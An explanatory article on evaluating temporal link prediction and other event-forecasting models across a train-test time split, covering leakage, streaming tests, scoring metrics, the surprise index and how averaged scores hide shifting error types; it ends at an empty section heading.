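# Evaluating predictive models over time: how performance and error types shift around a train-test split

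## What does it mean to split data by time and test a model on what follows?

A predictive model for events uses a record of past events to estimate what will happen next, such as whether a weather station will measure rain tomorrow, which product a customer will buy, or who will write to whom. Researchers can't directly check how well a model will predict the future, so they simulate this using past data. They pick a date in the past, train the model on everything before it, have the model predict everything after it, and summarize the result in one number.

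That number is an average over a period in which new people and products appear, old ones disappear, and many models continue to store events. The mistakes at the end of the test may differ in kind from those at the start, even if the average hardly changes. The basic vocabulary and most of the detailed evidence on this come from link prediction, the task of forecasting which members of a network will interact next.

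The data to be split is an *event stream*, a time-ordered list of events. *Exploring the Performance of Continuous-Time Dynamic Link Prediction Algorithms* (Romero, Buyl and colleagues, 2024) represents each event as a triple (u, v, t), meaning that source u interacted with destination v at time t. The sources and destinations are the nodes of the network. An *edge* is the pair (u, v) without the time, so the same edge can occur in many events. For example, *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports 125,235 events but only 3,125 distinct edges in the e-mails of the energy company Enron, about forty events per edge.

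### How a random split lets the future in

The standard way to test a model on data without dates is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them, and test on the rest. This random split works if the examples are independent of one another, but events usually are not. After a shuffle, the model trains on some of Thursday's events and is tested on some of Tuesday's, so it can use any information Thursday's events contain about Tuesday's.

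A random split can make a rainfall model look better at forecasting than it is. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of forecasts for Bangladesh, a random split leaves about 80% of the other stations' records for the forecast day in the training data. A flexible model that is given the station and the date can then learn that a particular day was wet across the country. Under that split, a model with only calendar information reached an AUC of 0.889 (AUC is a score, explained below, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1). No model scored that high when tested on later data, even with the previous week's rainfall as input. The best model with that input reached 0.879.

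The way data is split can inflate a model's score even when its inputs are carefully chosen. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) evaluates models that predict which lines of a program will disappear, using only facts known when a programmer wrote the line. With a split by file, the models put pairs of lines in the right order 83% of the time. The figure was about 75% with a split by commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together) and 72% when the models were trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Most of the excess seems to come from having lines of the same commit in both the training and test sets, and less of it from training on later dates.

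Other leaks are easier to overlook. In recommender systems, purchases by other customers after the test event can reveal which items were about to become popular. In the Diginetica dataset, *SplitLight* (2026) finds this leakage for 89% of test targets under a common procedure that holds out single interactions. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leaks, warns that preprocessing can cause them too. If an analyst rescales an input by its average over the whole record, that average includes the test period.

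How much harm a random split does depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares random splits with walk-forward tests, which train on an early stretch of data, test on the next one, then extend the training data and repeat. Early rounds of a walk-forward test have less training data, which would lower the score even if time order had no effect. The study therefore adds a control with equally small training sets but shuffled rows, and attributes only the remaining gap to time order. Random and walk-forward tests gave similar scores on foreign-exchange data, where past values should be of little help in predicting future ones. The study considers random splits adequate for data with no structure in time.

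### The cutoff and the streaming test

A *cutoff* is a moment that divides a stream of events into training data before it and test data after it, so later events can't affect what the model learns in training. In practice, researchers mostly use two cutoffs. They train on the first 70% of events, use the next 15% for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training), and test on the last 15%. These are percentages of events, not of time, so if a network grows busier, the last 15% of its events can cover much less than 15% of the time period.

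A model's weights and memory play different roles after the cutoff. *Weights* are the numbers that the model adjusts during training, and *memory* is its stored history. In an influential design by Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), described in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, each node's memory is a list of numbers that starts at zero and changes with every event involving that node, even after training has ended. The weights determine how each event changes the list. Memory can also be much simpler. In *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?*, Qarkaxhija and Scholtes (2026) keep tables of counts and recent contacts, and learn only 9 to 13 weights for combining them.

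Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, distinguish three tests by what may change after the cutoff:

- In the *deployed* test, nothing changes. The model keeps the weights and the memory it had at the cutoff.
- In the *streaming* test, the weights stay fixed but the memory keeps growing with test events.
- In the *live-update* test, the model may also retrain on the test events that have already gone by.

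Their benchmark, usually called TGB, uses the streaming test, as does most work on link prediction. *StreamTab* (2026) describes the test as a loop in which the tester takes the next batch of events, the model scores them from the history before that batch, and the tester adds the batch to the history only after that. The order matters because, as Rossi and colleagues point out, a model whose memory already contains an interaction has the answer it is supposed to predict. They chose batches of 200 events as a compromise between speed and keeping the memory up to date. The model therefore scores the last event in each batch without the previous 199 in memory.

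A model near the end of a streaming test has the same weights as at the start but a longer history. Any change in its score can come from the events or from the longer history.

Splitting by time does not prevent every leak either, because the loop can still release information too early. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, audited a related task in the same benchmark: predicting how a node will divide its coming interactions, such as a listener's time among music genres. The data have a clean 70/15/15 split, but on three of the four datasets each label summarises a day about five days after its timestamp, and the loop passes it to the model right after the timestamp, days before anyone could have known it. When they held each label back until its day was over, every method that relies on past labels lost between 3% and 17% of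 its score. On the fourth dataset, yearly trade between countries, the loop gives the model a year's trade before asking it to predict that trade, and a simple counter gets a perfect score.

### Events that never happened

An event stream lists only things that happened. A model that gave the top score to every possible message would be right about all the real ones but useless. The test therefore also needs *negative events*, which are made up and given the same time as a real event. The model should score them lower than the real events, which are called *positive events*.

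Ideally, testers would compare each positive with every other pair of nodes at that moment. But n nodes form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the pairs. A network of student messages from the University of California at Irvine, a small dataset by current standards, has 1,899 nodes and 59,835 messages. It has 3.6 million possible pairs at any moment, so an exhaustive test on the last 15% of messages would require about 32 billion scores. Testers therefore use a sample of the pairs. The common method, as Poursafaei and colleagues describe it, keeps the time and source of the real event and replaces its destination with a random one. With one negative per positive, half of the test consists of invented events, and the choice of replacements can change the result a great deal.

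Because the real and the invented message share a sender, this recipe tests only whether a model can predict whom the sender will write to, not whether the sender will write at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* that the sender's level of activity cancels out of the best possible score, so a model gains nothing in such a test by learning it.

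### Four ways to score a test

Suppose a model gives three positive events the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three negative events the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

A *confusion matrix* counts right and wrong decisions after the tester has chosen a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example gives:

| | Positive event | Negative event |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 2 true positives | 1 false positive |
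| Model rejects | 1 false negative | 2 true negatives |

A *false positive* is a negative event that the model classifies as real, and a *false negative* is a real event that it rejects. The counts of both errors depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive disappears, but the model rejects two real events instead of one.

*AUC* (area under the curve) measures performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positives the model accepts against the share of negatives it accepts as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half. The example has nine positive–negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, and the other two positives each score above two, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Romero and colleagues compute AUC separately for each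 batch and average the results, because a score of 0.6 early in the stream may not mean the same as 0.6 later.

To compute *average precision*, the tester goes down the list from the highest score, records at each positive the share of events so far that are positive, and averages those shares. In the example, the positives are in places 1, 3 and 4, so the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how many negatives the tester includes. With two copies of each negative, it falls to 0.70, while the AUC stays at 0.78.

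To compute *MRR* (mean reciprocal rank), the model ranks the true destination of each positive event among a set of candidates. Each event scores 1 divided by that rank, and the MRR is the average score. If the true destinations of three events rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Huang and colleagues prefer MRR to AUC and average precision because it measures how the true destination ranks against the other candidates for the same event, which is what a recommender or an alert system has to get right.

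An MRR is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates. Random ranking gives an average MRR of 0.75 with one negative and about 0.05 with 100. The score also depends on how ties are handled. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes count half of the tied negatives as ranking above the true destination, so if a model gives the true destination and 100 negatives the same score, the true destination ranks 51st and the MRR is 0.0196. A rule that only recognises repeated edges gets this same MRR on four of their datasets.

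The timing of memory updates can matter as much as the model. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes tested the same trained models twice on the Enron e-mails, against the same candidates. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.87 when they added each event to the history as soon as the model had scored it, and 0.52 when they added events in batches of 200.

### Three kinds of drift and a ten-day example

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives. The inputs can change, as when a new department starts sending mail and the typical sender has a shorter history than before. The frequency of the outcomes can change, as when people write twice as often even though their histories look the same as before. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when ten past messages between two people no longer mean that another will follow. A test with one negative per positive keeps the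 share of real events at one half in every period, so that share doesn't show changes in how often people write.

In a small invented example, five people, A to E, exchange one message a day. The messages on the six days before the cutoff are A→B, A→C, A→B, B→C, D→C and A→B. The messages on the four test days after it are A→B, D→B, D→B and E→B. Because there are so few events, there is no validation period and each event forms its own batch.

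| Test day | Question to the model | Days in memory | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A writes today. To whom? | 1 to 6 | B |
| 8 | D writes today. To whom? | 1 to 7 | B |
| 9 | D writes today. To whom? | 1 to 8 | B |
| 10 | E writes today. To whom? | 1 to 9 | B |

For MRR, the model ranks B among the other possible recipients. For a confusion matrix, AUC or average precision, it scores the real message and a made-up one from the same sender, such as A→B and A→C on day 7, without a label showing which is real. Its weights stay fixed after day 6, but its memory is updated with new messages. On day 8 the memory holds only one message from D, sent to C, and on day 9 it also holds one from D to B. On day 10 the model has to predict whom E will write to, with no message to or from E in its memory.

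## How does the cutoff sort nodes and edges into old, recurring and new?

In the ten-day example, the question on day 7 is much easier than the one on day 10, because A has a history and E has none. The number of unfamiliar people and pairs in a test depends on where the tester puts the cutoff. Romero and colleagues describe this effect using two dates for every node and edge.

### Birth, death and the three categories

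The *birth time* of a node or edge is the time of the first recorded event that involves it, and its *death time* is the time of the last. An edge that "dies" on day 5 has no recorded message after that day.

A cutoff then puts every node and every edge into one of three categories:

- *Past-only* items have a death time before the cutoff, so they occur only in the training data.
- *Recurring* items have a birth time before the cutoff and a death time after it, so they occur on both sides.
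- *New* items have a birth time after the cutoff, so they occur only in the test data.

Romero and colleagues call these historical, overlap and inductive. (An event exactly at the cutoff counts as test data.) With the cutoff between days 6 and 7, the example gives:

| Item | Birth | Death | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | 7 | recurring |
| A→C | 2 | 2 | past-only |
| B→C | 4 | 4 | past-only |
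| D→C | 5 | 5 | past-only |
| D→B | 8 | 9 | new |
| E→B | 10 | 10 | new |
| A | 1 | 7 | recurring |
| B | 1 | 10 | recurring |
| C | 2 | 5 | past-only |
| D | 5 | 9 | recurring |
| E | 10 | 10 | new |

An edge can be new even if both of its nodes are old. D and B both occur before the cutoff, but D first writes to B on day 8. D→B is easier to predict than E→B because D and B had both written to C, which connects them indirectly, while the record before the cutoff has no information about E.

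Indirect connections of this kind can be very informative. Fei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity*, rank candidates by random walks over past events, which can reach nodes that the source has never interacted with. Their method has no trained weights, yet it got the highest MRR on five of the seven datasets that they class as dominated by unseen pairs. So a new edge may still be predictable even though a model can't recognise it from memory.

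### Reading a birth-death diagram

A *birth-death diagram* has one point for each node or edge, with death time on the horizontal axis and birth time on the vertical axis. Death time can't be earlier than birth time, so every point lies on or below the diagonal. A vertical and a horizontal line at the cutoff divide this area into three regions. Past-only items are in the lower-left triangle, new items in the upper-right triangle, and recurring items in the lower-right rectangle.

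A point's distance from the diagonal shows how long the item lasted. A point on the diagonal is an item with a single event or several simultaneous ones. Romero and colleagues find a crowded diagonal in a dataset of Wikipedia edits, where each edge joins an editor to a page. Most of these pairs are active only briefly, so what a model stores about them soon goes out of date. The diagram also has points far to the lower right, for pairs that were active for nearly the whole month of data, and a model's memory of these pairs stays useful.

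Gaps in the diagram show quiet periods. Two weeks in which no edges are born leave an empty horizontal band, and two weeks in which none die leave an empty vertical one. The diagram for the student messages from Irvine (UCI) has an empty band shortly before the cutoff, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a holiday break. The model therefore ends its training on unusually quiet data. In a recording of face-to-face contacts at a high school, the points form squares one day wide.

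Plotting sources and destinations separately helps when they are different kinds of things. The MOOC dataset, which records students opening the materials of an online course, has 4,732 past-only nodes. All of them are students, because every item of course material occurs at least once in the test period. A single diagram for all nodes would hide that a model can learn about the items over the whole record, while many of the students it learned about do not appear in the test period.

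The diagram leaves out everything between the first event and the last. A→B represents four messages, on days 1, 3, 6 and 7, but it would be at the same point with only the messages on days 1 and 7. A point deep in the recurring region could therefore represent daily correspondence or two messages a year apart.

### The earlier edge plots

Two older plots by Poursafaei and colleagues show some of this detail. Their *temporal edge appearance* plot has a bar for each time step, with repeated edges in one colour and first-time edges in another. The *novelty index* is the average share of first-time edges per step, and it does not depend on the cutoff. In the ten-day example, first-time edges occur on days 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, so the novelty index is 0.6.

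Their *temporal edge traffic* plot shows when each edge occurs, with time on one axis and edges ordered by first occurrence on the other. Colours distinguish past-only, recurring and new edges. This plot can reveal differences that the first one misses. One of their datasets records which students in a dormitory are near each other, and another records food trade between countries. The two have similar proportions of repeated and first-time edges, but the trading pairs come back far more consistently. The best model on the trade data was among the worst on the dormitory data, and vice versa.

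Romero and colleagues object that past-only and recurring edges share a region in the traffic plot, which makes the two groups' sizes hard to compare by eye. Their own diagram separates the two groups and also works for nodes. It is better for seeing how a cutoff divides a dataset, but the traffic plot is still needed to see how regularly an edge recurs.

### The surprise index

The *surprise index* is the share of items in the test data that never occurred before the cutoff:

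surprise = new items / (new items + recurring items)

Poursafaei and colleagues defined surprise for edges, and Romero and colleagues also use it for nodes. It is the number of items born at or after the cutoff divided by the number that die at or after it. In the example, the test data contain three edges, of which D→B and E→B are new, so edge surprise is 2/3. They contain four nodes, of which only E is new, so node surprise is 1/4.

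Past-only items do not enter the formula. Poursafaei and colleagues measure how many training edges return with the *reoccurrence index*, the share of training edges that occur again in the test data. Here it is 1/4, because only one of the four training edges, A→B, occurs again. A model that accepts exactly the edges it has seen before, as the baseline EdgeBank does, rejects a new edge the first time it occurs, so high surprise indicates a risk of false negatives. The model also accepts past-only edges, which become false positives if the tester presents them as negative events, so low reoccurrence indicates a risk of false positives.

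Edge surprise is higher than node surprise in all thirteen datasets that Romero and colleagues examine, but it can also be lower. They illustrate this with four people, A to D, who are all in contact with one another both before and after the cutoff, which makes six recurring edges if direction is ignored. Some of the fractions in their illustration are wrong and are corrected here. If a newcomer E contacts only A, node surprise is 1/5 and edge surprise is 1/7. If two newcomers, E and F, contact only each other, node surprise is 2/6 and edge surprise is again 1/7. Edge surprise is lower in both cases, but it would be higher, at 4/10 against 1/5, if E were the only newcomer and contacted all four people. The case of E and F also contradicts the paper's remark that there are always at least as many new edges as new nodes, since it has two new nodes and one new edge.

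The index counts each edge once, however many events it has, and treats an edge as new for the whole test. In a streaming test, memory grows as events arrive, so it includes D→B by day 9. Only two of the four test events, those on days 8 and 10, involve an edge that is not in memory. In a deployed test, memory stops at the cutoff, so three events involve such an edge. The unfamiliar share of this test is therefore 2/3 by edges, 1/2 by events with a growing memory, and 3/4 by events with a frozen one.

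### Moving the cutoff

An earlier cutoff makes the test period longer and leaves less history for training. One might expect surprise to rise steadily as a result, but in the ten-day example it does not:

| Test share | Test days | New edges | Recurring edges | Edge surprise | Node surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9–10 | E→B | D→B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 8–10 | D→B, E→B | none | 1 | 1/3 |
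| 0.4 | 7–10 | D→B, E→B | A→B | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 6–10 | D→B, E→B | A→B | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 5–10 | D→C, D→B, E→B | A→B | 3/4 | 2/5 |

Moving the cutoff back never reduces the number of new edges, because an edge that first appears after the old cutoff also first appears after the earlier one. It never reduces the total number of test edges either, but surprise, the ratio of new edges to all test edges, can rise or fall. When day 8 is added to the test period, D→B loses its only training event and changes from recurring to new, so surprise rises to 1. Adding day 7 then adds A→B, which has a long history in the remaining training data. The number of new edges stays at two while the total grows to three, so surprise falls. In general, surprise falls whenever the number of recurring edges grows by a larger proportion than the number of new ones.

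The same reversals occur in real data. Romero and colleagues varied the test share from 10% to 50%. As it rose from 30% to 40%, edge surprise fell in two datasets, the Enron e-mails and a record of votes in the Canadian Parliament, where an edge runs from a member who votes for a bill to the member who sponsors it. In the Canadian data, node surprise rose substantially over the same interval, so the test had a larger share of unfamiliar members but a smaller share of unfamiliar pairs. Neither index alone is enough to judge whether the test became harder.

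Edge surprise in the Canadian data rises from about 0.15 with a test share of 10% to 0.425 with 15% and about 0.78 with 30%. Node surprise rises by only about 0.1 between test shares of 10% and 30%. Two researchers who use the same dataset with slightly different cutoffs could therefore be testing rather different abilities, one mostly the recall of old pairs and the other mostly the prediction of new ones.

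### Surprise in real datasets

The table gives the edge counts and both surprise indices that Romero and colleagues report for a 15% test share. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measure how many test events, rather than edges, involve a pair that occurred at any earlier time, including earlier in the test.

| Dataset | Past-only edges | Recurring edges | New edges | Edge surprise | Node surprise | Test events with a repeated pair |
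|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI messages | 17,069 | 657 | 2,570 | 0.796 | 0.196 | 82.1% |
| MOOC | 147,612 | 6,628 | 24,203 | 0.785 | 0.094 | 60.8% |
| Wikipedia edits | 13,667 | 2,046 | 2,544 | 0.554 | 0.257 | 89.2% |
| Canadian Parliament | 38,401 | 7,432 | 5,498 | 0.425 | 0.029 | 52.4% |
| Enron e-mails | 1,914 | 724 | 487 | 0.402 | 0.021 | 98.3% |
| US Congress | 18,884 | 5,857 | 1,682 | 0.223 | 0.106 | 77.2% |
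| UN trade | 10,595 | 24,347 | 1,240 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 99.1% |
| UN votes | 4,487 | 26,583 | 446 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 100.0% |

For the UCI messages, a list of pairs made at the cutoff and never updated would be of little use. It would contain only a fifth of the edges in the test, and 96% of its pairs would never occur again. A list that keeps growing does much better, because students who start writing to each other tend to continue. The figure of 82.1% seems to count a reply as a repeat of the same pair. If A→B and B→A are treated as different edges, 2,570 of the roughly 8,975 test events are first messages, and about 71% are still repeats.

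The Wikipedia data show the same difference between counting edges and counting events. More than half of the edges in the test set are new, but only about one edit in nine is the editor's first on that page. A memorising model with up-to-date memory would recognise the editor-page pair in the other eight.

In the UN data, an edge means that two countries both voted yes on an item. Almost no test edges are new (surprise is 0.017), and 86% of the training edges reappear in the test period. A model that memorises the training edges will therefore accept nearly every real event, so only negatives can test it, such as a familiar pair that did not vote together in a particular year.

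The two legislative datasets are harder for a model that memorizes past edges than some of their statistics suggest. Romero and colleagues list the Canadian data among the easy datasets because nearly all members appear before the cutoff. But almost half of the test events link members who had both appeared before, though never as a pair, and EdgeBank reached an AUC of only 0.60 on this dataset when Poursafaei and colleagues tested it against random negatives. In the US Congress data, which link legislators who sponsor the same bills, edge surprise is only 0.223. However, 76% of the training edges never recur, so a model that remembers every edge has many potential false positives.

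Other datasets are more extreme in both directions. Huang and colleagues report a surprise of 0.987 for a dataset of Amazon product reviews, whose 4.87 million reviews involve 4.73 million different pairs of customer and product. People rarely review the same product twice, so remembering pairs is little help. At the other end, *Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks* (2025) examines 36 months of calls and text messages. Of the edges in the first 30 months, 78% recurred in the last six, and only 3% of the edges in those six months were new.

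Published surprise values do not all measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues print the formula above but give 0.108 for the Wikipedia data, where Romero and colleagues give 0.554. The lower figure was probably computed by dividing the 2,544 new edges by the 23,621 test *events*, which gives the same value. *Temporal Graph Analysis with TGX* (Shirzadkhani, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software package for such statistics, agrees with Romero and colleagues on Wikipedia and UCI but reports 0.654 instead of 0.425 for the Canadian Parliament and 0.475 instead of 0.223 for the US Congress. A likely reason is that these two records have only 14 and 12 time steps. A cutoff at exactly 85% of the events would fall in the middle of a step, and the whole step has to go on one side or the other.

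Whether one counts edges or events can reverse the description of a dataset. *Temporal Sheaf Neural Networks with Dynamic Orthogonal Transport* (2026) describes the UCI messages as dominated by novelty, while Fei and colleagues describe them as dominated by pairs already seen. Both descriptions are defensible, because most of the edges in the test set are new even though most of the messages are repeats.

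### The categories need hindsight

A tester knows an edge's birth time as soon as its first event happens, but can't know its death time while events are still coming in. So "past-only" means only that the item does not occur again between the cutoff and the end of the record. Suppose the ten-day example had one more day, and A wrote to C on day 11. A→C would change from past-only to recurring, and edge surprise would fall from 2/3 to 2/4, even though the cutoff and the trained model were the same.

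The start of the record creates a similar problem. Two Enron employees who exchange an e-mail in the first recorded week may have been writing to each other for years, but their edge counts as born that week. Near the end, items have little time left to recur. When the test period is short, new items always lie close to the diagonal, so their short observed lifespans are not evidence that they are really short-lived.

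The categories are therefore a way to analyse a finished record. On day 7, A→B and A→C are both in the model's memory, but nobody can yet tell that one will occur again and the other will not. Giving the model that distinction as an input would leak future information into the test. A tester who uses the categories to choose negative events also relies on the complete record, even though the model receives only past events.

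## How can one overall score hide a change in the errors?

As new edges appear and old ones stop recurring, the balance between a model's false negatives and false positives can change during a test while the overall score stays the same.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

Suppose a test covers two months, each with 100 positive and 100 negative events. *Accuracy* is the share of events that the model classifies correctly.

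| | Month one | Month two | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| False negatives | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| False positives | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True negatives | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model makes 50 errors in each month, so its accuracy stays the same. But in month one it misses 10% of the real events and accepts 40% of the made-up ones, while in month two it misses 40% and accepts 10%. The last column shows balanced errors, which the model had in neither month. If a missed event counts five times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total rises from 90 to 210.

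A separate AUC for each month may not reveal the swap either. The model could rank events equally well in both months but give all of them lower scores in the second, so more real events fall below a fixed threshold. If the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width, lowering every score by about one standard deviation produces these counts, with an AUC of 0.86 in both months.

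Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, give a similar example from a factory, where a classifier's overall error rate stays the same while the share of defective products it catches falls from 0.75 to 0.25. With 20 defective products in every 100, for instance, its 20 errors could change from 5 missed products and 15 false alarms to 15 missed products and 5 false alarms. The Drift Detection Method, a widely used alarm for such changes, monitors only the total error rate, so it would not go off. Wang and Abraham instead track four rates: the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that the classifier labels correctly, and the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct.

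Even these four rates can stay the same when the errors change. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change without any change in the error rate. Suppose a model accepts equal numbers of messages from A to B and from A to C. At first, all the messages to B are real and all those to C are made up, and later this is reversed. Every cell of the confusion matrix stays the same, although the model's errors have moved from messages to C to messages to B. To detect this, a tester has to count errors separately for each edge in each period.

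### Busy periods count for more

Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies in the separate periods:

overall accuracy = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of events in the first period and a₁ is the accuracy in that period. MRR is combined the same way, but weighted by the number of positive events. If accuracy falls from 90% in a month with 1,000 events to 50% in a month with 100, overall accuracy is still 86%. The unweighted average of the two months is 70%.

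*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, works through the same arithmetic for two test groups. A model gets 90% of 10 cases right in one group and 80% of 90 cases in the other, so its accuracy is 85% as an equal average of the groups and 81% over all cases. For the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted cases that are really positive with the share of positives that the model accepts, the equal average is the lower figure, at 73.3% compared with 79.6% when computed from the summed counts. According to the guide, a pooled score describes a randomly chosen case and an equal average describes a randomly chosen group. For an event stream grouped by month, the pooled score therefore describes a typical event, while the equal average describes a typical month.

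Averaging over batches of equal size gives more weight to days with more events. With batches of 200 events, a day with 2,000 events fills ten batches and a day with 200 fills one.

### Pooling scores from different periods

Pooling periods also complicates AUC, because AUC compares events with one another. Suppose each period has one positive and one negative event, which score 0.4 and 0.3 in period one and 0.9 and 0.8 in period two. The model ranks the two events correctly in each period, so both AUCs are 1. Pooling the periods creates four positive–negative pairs, and in one of them the positive from period one (0.4) scores below the negative from period two (0.8). The pooled AUC is 0.75 only because all scores rose between the periods.

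Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

The weight λ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both events come from the same group. In the example, λ is 1/2, the AUC within periods is 1 and the AUC between them is 1/2, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. With ten periods of equal size and composition, λ is 1/10, so the pooled AUC depends mostly on comparisons between periods. If every score in each period were higher than all the scores before it, a model with perfect rankings within each period would have a pooled AUC of 0.55.

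Pooling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 events are real in period one and 10 of 100 in period two, and the model gives 0.9 to everything in the first period and 0.1 to everything in the second. It can't distinguish real events from false ones within either period, yet its pooled AUC is 0.90. Bulut found the same effect in data grouped by mathematics problem. A predictor estimated whether a language model's answer would be correct, using the model's internal signals after four tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Its AUC was 0.849 over all problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem. A link prediction test with one negative per positive prevents this inflation between periods, because half the events in every period are real.

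Other ways of grouping can still inflate a link predictor's AUC. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) grouped pairs of scientists by their distance in a co-authorship network. PropFlow, a method based on random walks, had an overall AUC 36.2% higher than its best AUC at any single distance. It beat preferential attachment, which multiplies the two nodes' numbers of contacts, only for pairs two steps apart, even though it seemed better overall.

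Romero and colleagues average AUC over batches because of these problems. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes the same remedy for cross-validation, where a separately trained model scores each part of the data, so the scales may differ. Averaging removes the bias from pooling, but the estimates vary a lot when the parts are small. In a streaming test, the scale can still shift as the memory or the events change.

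The average over batches hides that shift. In the four-score example the average is a perfect 1, but no fixed threshold works in both periods, because any threshold low enough to accept the real event at 0.4 also accepts the made-up one at 0.8. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) compares pooled AUC with AUC computed separately for each person and concludes that neither is always the right measure for practical use. A recommender that only ranks current candidates needs good rankings within each period, while a fraud alarm with a fixed threshold also needs scores that mean the same in March as in May.

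### Early errors and late errors

An average over batches also ignores their order. AUCs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have the same average as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, although the first model is getting worse and the second is improving. (Area under time, a summary for malware detectors, has the same limitation.)

Su and Wu (2024), in *Temporal-Aware Evaluation and Learning for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, found that link predictors with nearly equal scores can make their errors at different times. They tested six models on five datasets and mapped the number of errors per unit of time. Models with a separate memory, such as Rossi and colleagues' TGN, made more errors towards the end of the test. Models built on recurrent networks, such as JODIE, made more at the beginning. Models based on attention, which weights past events by relevance, had errors spread more evenly. On the MOOC data, TGN and JODIE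 had average precisions of 97.6% and 97.5%, so someone comparing them by this usual score would have almost no reason to prefer either.

Su and Wu also propose a measure of how much errors cluster in time. They add up the time from each error in a sample to the nearest other error, then do the same from randomly chosen moments to the nearest error. If errors cluster, the first sum is much smaller than the second. But the measure does not distinguish early clusters from late ones, and because the random moments are uniform in time, a burst of activity produces a cluster of errors even at a constant error rate. However, bursts can't explain why two families of models err at opposite ends of the same test, since both face the same events.

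Their theoretical claim that metrics such as AUC and average precision can't distinguish two sets of predictions with the same number of errors is too strong. The two months in the table above are a counterexample for metrics of this general type: both have 50 errors, but 69% of accepted events are real in the first month and 86% in the second. However, rearranging the events in time along with their scores doesn't change these metrics when they are computed over the whole test.

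### Results from tests divided into periods

More than a decade ago, Yang and colleagues tested simple formulas, which had no growing memory, on Facebook interactions, the Enron e-mails and two co-authorship networks. They kept the training data fixed, split the test data into five periods of equal length, and measured how well the formulas predicted new links in each. They expected the scores to fall from period to period because nodes tend to form fewer new links as time passes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, did fall steadily, but AUC went up and down.

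They concluded that AUC is deceptive and recommended the precision-recall area instead. But the steady fall in that area does not show that the formulas became worse at ranking, because the area, like average precision, also falls when real links become rarer among the candidates. If a predictor always accepts half of the real links and 1% of the other pairs, about 34% of the accepted pairs are correct when one candidate pair in 100 forms a link, but only about 5% are correct when one in 1,000 does. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the test period step by step, more of the same candidate pairs had formed links, and the precision-recall area rose. That area seems to have followed the frequency of new links at least in part, while AUC showed no steady decline in ranking.

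*Representation Learning over Dynamic Graphs* (Trivedi, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2018) divided its test into six time slots and tested its own model, DyRep, with fixed weights and a growing memory. On Social Evolution, a record of about two million communications among 100 people, DyRep's results became slightly worse over the six slots. Know-Evolve, an earlier model, kept a better average rank than DyRep's other rivals throughout, but the share of events for which it placed the true partner in the top ten fell considerably. This can happen because a true partner who slips from tenth to eleventh place drops out of the top ten but barely changes the average rank. On data from GitHub, no method declined much. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that this is because every slot had a similar share of nodes without any history.

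The curves do not isolate the effect of ageing, because Trivedi and colleagues retrained three of the rival models before each new slot but kept DyRep's weights frozen. They also removed candidates that would form a pair already seen in the test, so the models may have had fewer wrong candidates to rule out for later events. Su and Wu, who class DyRep as a recurrent model, found that recurrent models made more errors early in the test, though they used different datasets and a different measure. The direction of change may therefore depend on more than the model's design.

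An average can also stay level over time while some of the results it combines rise and others fall. RegimeFormer, a model by Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026), predicts how mutations affect proteins. They froze the model and tested it on experiments released after a cutoff. The average rank correlation between predictions and measurements (1 would be a perfect ordering) fell from 0.591 to 0.585, a change of −0.006 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.007. The interval excludes a loss of 0.05, the largest they had decided in advance to accept. But results for individual experiments rose or fell, and Ma and colleagues warn that the stable average does not guarantee stable performance on any one experiment. Some of this variation would occur by chance even if nothing had changed.

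### How long should a period be?

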